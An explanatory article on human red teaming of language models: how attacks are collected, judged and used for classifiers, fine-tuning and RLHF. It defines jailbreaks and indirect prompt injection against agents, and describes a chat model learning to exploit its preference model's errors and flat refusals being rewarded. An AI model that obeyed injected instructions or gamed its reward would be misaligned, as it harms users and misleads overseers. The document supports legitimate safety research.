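# Human red teaming as a source of data, and whether it makes language models less harmful

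## What is adversarial data collection?

Adversarial data collection means having people write inputs intended to make a particular AI model fail, and keeping the results as training or test data. Language model developers use it mostly to reduce harmful output. They pay or invite people to provoke a model into producing something it should not, then use the saved conversations to train and test the next version. Provoking a model this way is called red teaming, an older term for deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses.

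### Where harmful output comes from

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by processing a very large amount of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, the developer refines the model with smaller amounts of chosen material, often by rewarding the kinds of reply people prefer.

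Most of what a language model can do comes from pre-training, and so does most of its harmful output. A model trained on internet text learns to continue insults, propaganda and advice on fraud along with everything else. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites an early measurement on GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, in which between 4.3 and 6.1 per cent of prompts drew a toxic continuation, depending on the form of the prompt and the settings. Developers filter their training text, which can reduce specialised risks such as advice on weapons but does little about plain offensive language because the datasets are too large to clean, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. They address what remains in post-training, usually by teaching the model to refuse some requests.

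"Harmful" has meant quite different things in different studies. For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) used a standard of manners, asking people for messages that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Their model was meant to detect such messages, not write replies. In Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) left "harmful" undefined and let the attackers decide what counted. The attackers elicited hate speech and incitement to violence, but also subtler harms, such as help with lying and cheating.

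By 2026 red-teaming instructions varied even more widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and found instructions that ran from an open invitation to find any bad behaviour to a single named risk such as cybersecurity. In their own simulations, one of the most specific targets was instructions for making the poison ricin. The systems under attack had also changed, from chat models to deployed agents. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, which it uses to pursue a goal with little supervision. Its harmful output may be an action, such as a payment or an email that forwards private files.

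A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to do what its safety training should have made it refuse, and the attacker is normally the person typing. In prompt injection, the attacker hides the attack in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect what the model does. The user may be the victim without knowing it. Usage varies a little. A taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, which the OECD summarises, calls this hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection and also lists a "direct" kind.

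### Why ordinary test questions miss failures

Testing a model on a sample of the questions people usually ask is a good way to find common failures but a poor way to find rare ones. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one ordinary request in 100,000. If *p* is that failure rate and a tester draws *n* requests at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a thousand requests, that is about 1 per cent. A service that answers a million ordinary requests a day would still produce about ten harmful replies daily, not counting any that users deliberately provoke.

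Attackers read each reply, guess what the model handles badly and try that next, so they may take only minutes to find a failure that is rare in ordinary use. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues argued similarly in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017) that researchers usually tested language software on data that resembled its training data, which taught them to ignore whatever was rare in both. They also warned that users would attack any released system just for the fun of breaking it.

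On 23 March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to the company's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), staff had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. Microsoft also already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which some 40 million people were using. Within 24 hours of Tay's launch, a group of users acting together exploited a weakness that the company had overlooked. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) report in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that Tay posted racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and that Microsoft shut it down in less than a day.

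According to Microsoft, the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience. They therefore showed how the bot treated people who wanted a pleasant chat, and 40 million such people in China could not have shown much else. This seems to explain much of why Microsoft was unprepared for the users who brought Tay down, who wanted something different from the bot.

Tay is an imperfect guide to later systems because it picked up habits of speech from the people it talked to, so its attackers were partly teaching it the language it then posted. Miller and colleagues argue that software that learns from its users always has this vulnerability and that its developers should expect it. The weights of a current chat model normally stay fixed during a conversation, so an attacker has to bring out something the model can already do. The episode is good evidence that friendly testing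 misses hostile use, but weaker evidence of what an attack on a modern system looks like.

### Three uses for one attack

In this field, an attack is a single attempt to make a model produce harmful output, using one or more messages. Developers can use records of attacks to discover failures, train the model against them, or measure how often it fails. Ganguli and colleagues set out to do all three at once. An invented conversation shows how a single transcript can serve each purpose.

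Suppose a tester tells an office assistant that a colleague is retiring and asks for a short verse for his card. The assistant writes a pleasant one. She then asks for a version that will embarrass him about his baldness in front of the whole department. The assistant offers two drafts, the first ridiculing him for four lines and the second joking about his coffee instead. She marks the first draft as more harmful and scores her attempt as a success.

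For discovery, somebody only needs to read this exchange. The company then knows that its assistant will help to humiliate a private person, which perhaps nobody had thought to check. For training, the two drafts and her judgement of them are valuable because an algorithm can use the contrast to make replies like the second more likely. For measurement, her attempt counts towards the attack success rate, which is 20 per cent if testers make 100 attempts and 20 succeed. The developer can also keep her two messages in a static test set, a fixed list of prompts to put to every later model.

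These purposes conflict. Once a model has trained on the retirement card, a good answer to it proves very little, so Dinan and colleagues split every round of attacks into separate portions for training and testing. The purposes also require different amounts of data, since one transcript can reveal a failure but training takes thousands. Ganguli and colleagues collected 17,739 attacks on the one model whose conversations supplied their training data, and no more than about 3,100 on any other.

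The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it depends on who or what judges success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 520 responses from one model to several automatic judges. The rate was 1.9 per cent under one judge, 7.7 per cent under another, and 5.0 per cent under a human annotator. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate, and only five had developed their own definition of harm.

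Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection had declined over time as training methods improved, but Help Net Security put the rate at about 50 per cent when attackers get ten attempts. Both can be true, since a defence that stops most single attempts may still fail against repeated ones.

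### From war games to frontier models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began using red teams against classified computer systems, and the practice then spread through commercial security.

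Security red teams attacked systems that other people had already built. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest that included both building and attacking, which ran three times in 2015 with 116 teams. Some teams wrote a program to a specification, such as a bank and its cash machine. Others looked for defects and had to prove each one with a test case. The builders then repaired their programs. Teams that found the same defect had to share the points for it, which encouraged attackers to look for different ones.

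Ettinger and colleagues applied the format to language in 2017. Their "breakers" took a sentence that a system could probably handle and changed it slightly. For example, "I love this movie!" in a film review became "I'm mad for this movie!", which a crude program might read as a complaint. Dinan and colleagues replaced the expert teams with crowdworkers, people paid per task through an online labour platform, and retrained the model after each round of attacks. Ganguli and colleagues then had crowdworkers attack general-purpose chat assistants and collected 38,961 attacks.

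Fixing failures works differently in language models than in ordinary software. In the largest of the 2015 contests, builders resolved 2,252 failing test cases with 375 fixes, because many of the failures shared the same bug. Correcting a bug in the code fixes every failure it caused. A language model has no such line of code to correct. The developer can retrain it on examples of bad and better replies, but must then test how far the improvement extends beyond those examples.

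Majumdar and colleagues recall that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background had heard of red teaming. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. Red teaming is now a standard part of testing frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that it has entered regulation through the European Union's AI Act. However, people no longer write most of the attacks in research. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 38 relied on people and 190 were automated, with a model or program producing the attacks.

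Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming lost part of its original purpose as the field grew. Military red teams questioned whether a plan was sound before anyone acted on it, whereas AI companies mostly look for flaws in a model they have already built. This is a fair criticism of red teaming as a whole, but adversarial data collection has a narrower purpose and needs a finished model to attack, so it should be judged by how well it serves that purpose.

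### Two claims to test

The case for paying people to attack language models depends on two claims. The first is that training on human attacks lowers harmful output. Dinan and colleagues made a strong version of this claim in 2019, proposing that a model needs adversarially collected data to withstand adversarial people. Showing that the training works requires a drop in failures on attacks that nobody collected, not only on the collected ones. The drop must also be larger than the same amount of ordinary data would produce, and the model can't achieve it by refusing everything.

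The other claim is that people can find the failures that matter. This was easy to believe about the harms studied in 2019, such as insults, which almost anyone can recognise. It is harder to believe about failures that occur once in a million conversations or that only a chemist would notice. Ganguli and colleagues encountered the second problem in 2022, when some of their crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs and the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers.

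## How is a human red-teaming exercise run?

A human red-teaming exercise can be twenty people on video calls or a public contest with thousands of entrants, but the organisers face much the same decisions each time, and each decision affects which failures end up in the data. They choose which harms to look for, recruit and instruct attackers, give them a version of the model, record and judge their attempts, and pass the results to people who can change the model.

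### Choosing the harms

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs exercises with outside experts. Staff begin with threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong, who would suffer and who or what would cause it. They consider where the new model is likely to be more capable, what went wrong with earlier models and how people will probably use it. For GPT-4, this led them to prioritise the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, misinformation and bias mattered more.

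Employees usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and the outside experts then narrow or widen the list. This is sensible, but the search then starts from what the company already expects to find.

### Recruiting the attackers

Organisers can hire crowdworkers, invite subject experts, offer prizes to the public, or recruit people from a group that the model is likely to harm. Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 American crowdworkers, while OpenAI invites experts. The security company Gray Swan runs contests on its Arena platform, which it relaunched in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans assume to be less able than graduates of the capital's prestigious universities (2026, *Dark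 and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*).

| Attackers | Cost | Skill | What they tend to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Ganguli and colleagues) | $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations on the main platform | No expertise required; ability varies widely | Offensive language, discrimination, help with lying and cheating |
| Subject experts (Ahmad and colleagues) | High, in both money and staff time | Knowledge of a field, region or language | Dangerous capabilities, and errors that a layperson could not judge |
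| Prize contestants (Kahn) | $300,000 in prizes for one contest | Persistence and, increasingly, technical ability | Ways around a model's safeguards |
| Members of an affected group (Kim and colleagues) | $38 for a session of 2 to 2.5 hours | Personal experience of the prejudice | Stereotypes, including subtle ones |

Crowdworkers' labour is cheap. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that they spent at least $60,000 on it, or about $1.50 per attack, although engineering and computing raised the full cost at least tenfold. About 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks, so a dataset with hundreds of contributors may mostly reflect the ideas of a few dozen. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, even though they had trained the models partly on code. Anthropic's own staff also found types of successful attack that the crowdworkers' data lacked.

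Experts know what to ask for and can tell whether the answer would work. Before OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, for example, scientists assessed how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may be unable to afford this kind of testing at scale. They also see a conflict of interest, since an expert who tries an unreleased model gets a head start on rivals in research or business.

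Prizes attract people a company might never have thought to hire. The best performer on the original Arena, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. The contest that accompanied the relaunch focused on indirect prompt injection against agents, and Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI contributed prize money. Setting up such attacks takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it tries to keep its community of about 15,000.

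People from an affected group can draw on what they know about the harm. The Korean participants, who had 45 minutes each, made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 of them successful. One, a private tutor, used what older colleagues had told him about parents who wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. Participants also marked 27 instances in which the model described discrimination against people like them as a fact of life, without criticising it. A filter that looks for insults would probably miss these replies. Several participants believed that outsiders could not have attacked the model as effectively, but Kim and colleagues recruited no outsiders for comparison.

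### Paying them

Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers for each completed set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some workers wrote a template and changed a word or two each time. These near-copies add little new information, and they distort the attack success rate because each one counts as a separate attempt.

Paying attackers for success causes a different problem. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) warn in *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, that attackers already drift towards familiar weaknesses and that rewarding easily identified harms makes this worse. An attacker who has found one weakness earns most by exploiting it again, and has little reason to pursue a subtle harm that the judges might not recognise. If attackers also grade their own attempts, they have a financial incentive to exaggerate their success.

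One remedy is to give less credit for duplicates, as the organisers of the 2015 programming contests did. Another is to pay people for their time, as Weidinger and colleagues did, at or above the local living wage, so that nobody had a reason to rush. An hourly wage does not reward ingenuity either, so the organisers depend more on good instructions.

### Open-ended instructions or assigned targets

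Ganguli and colleagues told their attackers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a short list of example topics. The researchers considered being more specific, for instance by mentioning code, but decided against it to encourage creativity.

Weidinger and colleagues assigned the targets instead. For each conversation, a program filled in a template with up to five instructions:

- a rule from the company's safety policy that the attacker should make the model break
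- how aggressive to be
- a kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information
- a topic, which the attacker chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a Google model under these instructions, averaging about 16 turns each.

The usual argument for open instructions is that they let attackers range more widely, but in one comparison they gave only slightly broader coverage at best. The researchers took just under 4,000 conversations each from *STAR*, Anthropic's crowdworkers and the 2023 DEF CON contest, and sorted them by topic into 20 clusters. By their counts, the three largest clusters held 56 per cent of the *STAR* conversations, 52 per cent of Anthropic's and 43 per cent of DEF CON's.

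The attacks differed more clearly in topic. The *STAR* attackers concentrated on gender stereotypes, racism and medicine, as their instructions directed. Anthropic's attackers concentrated on malicious acts, sexually explicit fiction and crime, and many DEF CON contestants tried to obtain passwords and personal data, although the organisers had not singled out these areas. The three groups attacked different models in different years, so the instructions may not explain all of the differences.

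Random assignment also allowed fair comparisons between targets. The model was no more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender than about another. But it was more likely to produce them about some combinations of race and gender, including some groups of non-white women. An open-ended exercise might include too few attacks on each combination to detect this.

However, attackers mostly find what is on the list. Weidinger and colleagues add that people can keep only so many instructions in mind, and that experts may find them a hindrance. They also examined conversations that real users of a Google system had flagged as bad. These were most often about everyday advice and computer code, and none of the three red-teaming datasets fully covered them. Asking people to attack a model, however the instructions are worded, seems to miss many of the failures that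 users encounter without trying.

Even small changes in instructions may affect how often attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues rewrote instructions from five real exercises in 45 ways and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. The success rate was 15.1 per cent with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7 per cent without them. On the most heavily guarded model, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.3 per cent when the instructions named a specific harm such as making ricin.

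People might react differently. A human attacker told to ask about ricin may know not to name it. The results for examples and definitions are also weaker evidence than they look, because the five original texts differed in more ways than whether they had these features. Still, a low success rate may partly reflect how the instructions were written.

### Giving access and keeping records

Attackers can work on a model before or after the developer adds safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by release. Testing a version with safeguards shows which risks remain. Testing the released product is the most realistic option, but by then the public is already using it. Gray Swan offers only models with safeguards on its public Arena, but it also runs private contests, sometimes with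 models that lack them, for vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

The interface also affects the results. Programmers can send a model large numbers of prompts through a direct connection, while attackers using the ordinary consumer product act more like typical users. Ganguli and colleagues built an interface that showed two replies at every turn and asked the attacker to pick the more harmful one. This gave attackers two chances per turn to catch a failure and produced the comparisons the researchers needed for training.

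A useful record contains more than the conversation. OpenAI often asks its experts for the type of harm, a severity rating and their reasons for it. Kim and colleagues also had participants mark the passage on which they based their judgement. Agents are harder to record because the harmful step may be a call to another system. Ahmad and colleagues expect that record-keeping will have to change to capture such steps.

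### Deciding what counts as harmful

Having attackers rate their own attacks costs the least, because they have already read the whole conversation. But attackers have a stake in the rating. When Ganguli and colleagues asked other people to rate a sample of the attacks, the raters often disagreed.

Weidinger and colleagues treated disagreement between raters as information. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then added their own rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. Judging conversations this way takes a lot of time. Participants spent 1,622 hours on it, slightly more than the 1,614 hours they spent attacking the model.

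Agreement between raters was still moderate, at 0.50 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their written reasons helped explain why. Some raters thought a story containing a stereotype broke the rule against promoting stereotypes, while others thought it merely depicted one. A majority vote would have hidden this ambiguity, which the company can fix by rewriting the rule.

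Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether raters judged hate speech and stereotypes differently when they belonged to the targeted group. These raters found a violation in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for other raters. (Both figures come from the paper's results table; its text gives 30 per cent for the other raters.) The gap was clear for hate speech, at 50 against 41 per cent, but for stereotypes it was small enough to be due to chance. Raters from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes.

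The same study includes the comparison missing from Kim and colleagues' work. Half of the attacks on a demographic group came from its members and half from outsiders. Members made the model break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of attempts and outsiders in 29 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Members may still find subtler failures that a success rate does not capture, but there is better evidence for involving them as judges than as attackers.

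Participants may not trust their own reactions, even when they are the judges. The Korean participants could mark a reply as too ambiguous to judge, and did so 14 times. Many deliberately classed arguments based on statistics as safe even though the arguments upset them, because they thought a good evaluator should put feelings aside. Organisers who recruit people for their personal experience should probably tell them that this experience counts as evidence.

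In most of these exercises, the company decides what counts as harmful. Google wrote the rules that the *STAR* raters applied. At OpenAI, staff decide after an exercise whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. After interviewing 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that people construct harmfulness through choices like these rather than simply discovering it through testing. Their argument is persuasive for stereotypes, where reasonable people disagree about what is harmful, but less so for poison recipes, where the hard part is knowing whether the recipe works.

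### Passing the findings on

Outside red teamers testing GPT-4o, OpenAI's speaking model, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built a safeguard and an automated test to detect when the model used a voice other than the approved ones. For DALL-E 3, staff had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red teamers' and turned the results into a test they could easily repeat.

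*Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside companies, found that teams often red-team a product when it is finished and about to launch, which is too late for their findings to influence its design. Findings can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) warns that exposing a little-known attack could help people misuse the model, so companies have to control who sees the records.

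### What the work does to people

In late 2024, there was little research on how red teaming affects the people who do it, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). Most of the relevant evidence came from content moderators, who review disturbing posts for online platforms and have reported lasting trauma.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teamers face an additional risk. Unlike moderators, who look at harmful material, red teamers play someone who wants it and get the model to produce it. This can lead to moral injury, the guilt or shame that people feel after acting against their own values. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent it. The paper cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric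 shocks to a character they knew was not real.

Interviews support the idea. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) found that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about what they had made the model produce. However, only nine of the 67 workers surveyed did any red teaming, and most of those nine also did other content work. The study's link between longer exposure and poorer sleep comes from the whole sample, which was mostly moderators.

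Kim and colleagues measured participants' mood before and after the task. Distress rose sharply (by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes), and negative emotion rose almost as much. Participants became more conscious of the stigma and thought that others valued their group less, while their own self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions, including a pounding heart and a feeling of shame, that were worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short, and many were proud of the work. The study had no control group, and the second measurement came straight after the task, so the results are good evidence of short-term distress but cannot show whether it lasted.

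Anthropic's participants had a much milder experience. Ganguli and colleagues reported that their attackers enjoyed the task, though the published ratings come from the people who reviewed transcripts. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 questionnaires, rating how upset they felt at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. Answering was optional, which may have lowered the average. It probably also helped that attackers could avoid any subject that troubled them, and that reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it. The Korean participants had to get the model to express contempt for people like themselves, because that was the purpose of the exercise.

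Both teams took precautions against distress. Ganguli and colleagues warned people about the content, encouraged breaks, paid reviewers by the hour and gave them a shared chat channel with the researchers. Kim and colleagues screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and turned away seven. They let participants stop at any time on full pay, and researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. After the task, participants were given a breathing exercise, a debriefing and an offer of free counselling. Neither team compared people who had these protections with people who did not, so it is unclear how much the protections helped.

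All nine red teamers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional help, but only five had used it. One red teamer preferred to work from a list of ready-made prompts because it was reassuring not to have invented them. However, the main reason to use a person is that they can adapt to the model's replies, and a tester who works through a fixed list no longer does so.

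## How are collected attacks used to make a model safer?

A red-teaming exercise produces a set of transcripts, usually with judgements about which replies were harmful. Developers use these in four main ways, often combining several. Safety classifiers and rejection sampling screen the chat model's replies without changing its weights, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) change the model itself.

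| Route | What it takes from the transcripts | What the developer trains | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | Messages labelled safe or unsafe | A separate model that labels text | The usual reply, or a stock one if the classifier flags something |
| Fine-tuning | Attacks, each paired with a safe reply | The chat model | A reply from the retrained model |
| Rejection sampling | Pairs of replies with the worse one marked | A preference model, which scores replies | The best-scoring of several replies |
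| RLHF | The same pairs, and the attackers' messages | A preference model, then the chat model | A reply from the retrained model |

In the earlier example of the retirement card, the tester marked the draft that ridiculed her colleague's baldness as more harmful than the one that joked about his coffee.

### Blocking text with a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Xu, Ju and colleagues built one at Facebook for *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). To collect training data, they asked crowdworkers to goad several chatbots into offensive replies in conversations of 14 turns. The crowdworkers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. This produced 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40 per cent of the messages were offensive, and the crowdworkers had written two-thirds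 of those.

In training, the classifier reads a message and the conversation before it, then estimates the probability that the message is offensive. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights when the estimate differs from the human label. The earlier messages matter because "I completely agree" can be harmless or offensive, depending on what it answers.

Xu and colleagues then ran the classifier on both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. If it flagged either, the system sent a stock reply or suggested a new topic picked at random from 1,087 safe ones. The developer can improve such a classifier without changing the chatbot. But the classifier can let offensive replies through, or spoil ordinary conversations by flagging too much. Running it also takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an openly released chatbot can remove the classifier.

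Newer classifiers can stop a reply before it is finished. The one in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the full reply will be harmful, and the system can cut the reply off at that point. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two layers. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model reasons about those and blocks high-risk replies. Most conversations never reach the slower model, which saves computing power, but it also can't block replies in dangerous conversations that the fast classifier misses. On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system caught 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity ones.

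OpenAI trains the chat model and the classifiers separately to handle dangerous biology requests, so that they are less likely to share weaknesses. If a developer trained both on the same few thousand attacks, an attack unlike any of them might well get past both.

### Fine-tuning on safe replies

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Here, the examples pair attacks with the replies the developer wanted, and training makes each token of those replies more probable. For the retirement card, someone might write a warm verse that doesn't mention the man's head.

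The attackers' transcripts supply the malicious prompts for training, but not the good replies. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) note in *GPT-Red* that fine-tuning needs complete demonstrations of good behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the malicious prompts and a way to reward good replies. Writing thousands of good replies is slow. A developer can save time by using the same refusal for every attack, but the model then learns little except when to refuse.

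Xu and colleagues developed another method, which they called "baked-in" safety. They ran their classifier over the chatbot's ordinary training conversations. Wherever it flagged the last message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They trained the chatbot on these edited conversations so that it could run without the classifier, which took less computation.

A chatbot that has never seen an insult has not learned how to answer one, and these chatbots often copied the user's words. The researchers therefore altered the offensive conversations, although deleting them would have been simpler. They also had to choose how often to train on the altered examples, since these could outnumber the normal ones in offensive internet data. A weakness of this method is that the chatbot learns any mistakes the classifier makes, and these are harder to correct once they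 are in the chatbot's weights.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to recognise a style of attack more than the harm behind it. *AutoRed* (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on 2,000 machine-written attacks. The model improved a great deal on the paper's own test set, and the paper attributes this to the test prompts being similar in style to the training prompts.

### Learning from pairs of replies

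Choosing the worse of two replies is easier than writing a good one. A preference model is trained on such choices to score any reply, with less harmful replies scoring higher. Ganguli and colleagues used the choices their attackers made at every turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains how the same company, Anthropic, trained these models. The paper's main dataset held 42,000 comparisons from red teaming, about four per conversation.

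The preference model turns two scores into a probability that a person would judge one reply less harmful than the other:

*p* = σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *s*₁ is the score of the reply that the attacker judged less harmful and *s*₂ the score of the more harmful one. The loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible, is −log *p*, or

loss = −log σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

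Suppose the preference model scores the coffee joke 1.2 and the ridicule −0.3. The difference is 1.5, so *p* is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. The model already ranks the two drafts as the tester did, so training changes it only slightly. If she had marked the coffee joke as more harmful, *p* would be about 0.18, the loss about 1.70, and the correction more than four times as strong.

Only the difference between the two scores affects the preference model's loss, so scores of 101.2 and 99.7 give the same loss as any other pair 1.5 apart. The model therefore learns which of two replies is less harmful, but not whether either is acceptable. If the assistant writes two cruel replies, the tester still has to pick one as worse, and training raises the score of the other.

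The loss also treats every choice as correct. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, when chance would give 50. They left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, which probably removed some of the noise.

They also couldn't train on attacks alone. A preference model trained mainly to judge harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply, presumably because the least harmful reply to an attack is often unhelpful. So they added comparisons from ordinary conversations, in which people had chosen the more helpful reply.

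### Rejection sampling

The quickest way to use a preference model is rejection sampling, in which the chat model writes several replies and the user sees only those the preference model scores highest. Ganguli and colleagues generated 16 replies at each turn and showed the attacker the best two.

Suppose an attack gives each of the 16 replies an independent 80 per cent chance of being harmful. All 16 would be harmful about 2.8 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁶). With a perfect scorer, a user shown only the best reply would see a harmful one only in those cases, instead of 80 per cent of the time. If the user saw the two best replies, as in Anthropic's interface, at least one would be harmful about 14 per cent of the time.

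Real systems do worse, partly because attacks differ in strength. Suppose four attacks in five produce a harmful reply every time and the fifth never does. The average rate of harmful replies is still 0.8, but 16 replies are no better than one, and the user gets a harmful reply 80 per cent of the time. Extra replies help only against attacks that the model resists some of the time.

Even small scoring errors can greatly increase the chance that the user gets a harmful reply. A preference model might score every harmless reply correctly but score one harmful reply in ten as harmless. Of the 16 replies, an average of 3.2 will be harmless, and about 1.3 will be harmful but scored as harmless. If the system picks at random among the replies scored as harmless, the user gets a harmful one about 29 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as with a perfect scorer. Generating a hundred replies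 would hardly help, because it would add both kinds in the same proportion.

Rejection sampling also takes a lot of computation, since the system writes 16 replies for every one or two it shows. Bai and colleagues raised their crowdworkers' pay after the workers pointed out that conversations with this system were slower.

### Using the scores as a reward

RLHF uses the same preference model to change the chat model itself. The developer has the chat model write a new reply to each message people wrote. The preference model scores each reply, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This stage needs only the tester's request for an embarrassing verse, not the two drafts, because the chat model keeps writing new ones. Most of the computation for RLHF happens during training, and afterwards the chat model writes one reply at a time as usual.

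Bai and colleagues used this reward:

reward = score − λ · *D*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chat model's choice of words has moved from where it started. The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The researchers set λ at 0.001, and *D* typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. By the formula above, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another has only a 52.5 per cent chance of being preferred, and the researchers suspected the penalty was unnecessary.

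The main danger is that the chat model learns to exploit the preference model's mistakes. To test for this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a chat model to maximise the scores from one preference model and also scored it with the other. The two sets of scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the scores used as the reward rose above the others. By then the chat model was getting better at raising its score from one particular preference model, and not necessarily at anything else. This test would not reveal mistakes that both preference models might share.

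The attackers' task caused another problem, because whenever an attacker picked the more harmful reply, the conversation continued from it. Later turns therefore had many examples of what to avoid but few of a skilful answer to someone with bad intentions, such as explaining the objection and trying to talk the person out of it, and a flat refusal was enough to score well. Bai and colleagues recommended that anyone collecting data mainly to train a harmless model should have people choose the better reply instead.

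### Attacking the retrained model

Retraining makes the old transcripts less useful, because many of the attacks in them no longer work and the preference model was trained on few replies like the new model's. Developers therefore have people attack the new model, add the new transcripts to the old ones and train again.

Roughly once a week for about five weeks, Bai and colleagues trained a new preference model and a new chat model on all the data collected so far. RLHF tends to make a model's replies more alike, so they had crowdworkers talk to several versions at once to keep the data varied. The comparisons became harder as the replies improved. Their final preference model correctly predicted people's choices 74 per cent of the time in conversations with the original model, but only 67 per cent with the latest models.

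The weekly rounds show that fresh data can improve a preference model in general. They are weaker evidence for repeated red teaming, because all 22,000 comparisons they produced were about helpfulness and they included no attacks.

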